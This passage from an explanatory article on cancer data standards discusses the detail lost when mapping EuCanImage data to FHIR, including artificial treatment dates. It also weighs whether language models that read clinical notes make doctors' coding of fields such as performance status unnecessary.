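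Mapping data to a standard can also lose detail. EuCanImage grouped uncommon values under "other" and sometimes replaced specialised tumour grades with generic ones, such as "1 on a scale of 1 to 5". The project also wanted to record the number of cycles, the dose and the accumulated dose in one entry, but FHIR's resource for drugs given to a patient could not hold all three together.

To protect patients' privacy, the project collected the length of each treatment instead of its dates. The same FHIR resource accepts only dates, so the team entered artificial ones beginning on 1 January 1970. These preserve the length of each treatment, but two drugs that Berg took one after the other could appear to have started on the same day. A model that needed their order would have to get it from another source.

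### Whether language models make coding unnecessary

LLMs weaken the case for asking doctors to fill in forms. If software can read "multiple liver metastases" and record M1, an oncologist can write a normal letter instead. The software can also reread old documents when a new question arises. A hospital that kept its pathology reports could search them for low HER2 scores as soon as the new drug appeared, without waiting for a committee to add a field. The Modena database doesn't allow this kind of search because the hospital converted only coded data, leaving the table for clinical notes empty.

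This argument is strongest for facts that doctors already write down clearly, but it fails for those they never record. A form can prompt an oncologist to assess performance status while the patient is still in the room, which software that reads the notes a week later cannot do. A hurried doctor may respond to the prompt by accepting last month's score without thinking, but it at least creates an opportunity to record the value.

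LLMs also need a definition of what to extract. In the UNC study, researchers gave the models the registry's official coding instructions, and Ontada put the values it extracted into the mCODE format. If one hospital's software counts any tumour growth as progression and another's requires the oncologist's agreement, their data will not be comparable, however accurately each extracts it. Coding standards may therefore become more useful for defining what software should extract, even as doctors spend less time entering codes themselves.

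Extracting laboratory results from free text is unnecessary. The laboratory that sequenced Berg's tumour had the EGFR result as structured data before it produced the PDF. An LLM can usually recover the result from the PDF, but this extra step can introduce errors, and the hospital has to check the output. If the laboratory sent the coded value with the PDF, neither the oncologist nor the hospital would have to enter anything, and the full report would still be available for details the code left out.

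Performance status is different because it begins as a doctor's judgement. As a compromise, an LLM could suggest a score from the notes for the oncologist to confirm or correct. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning some clinics to the suggested score and others to an empty compulsory field, and having an independent clinician assess a sample of patients on the same day. It could compare how often each method produced the right score and how much of the oncologist's time it took.
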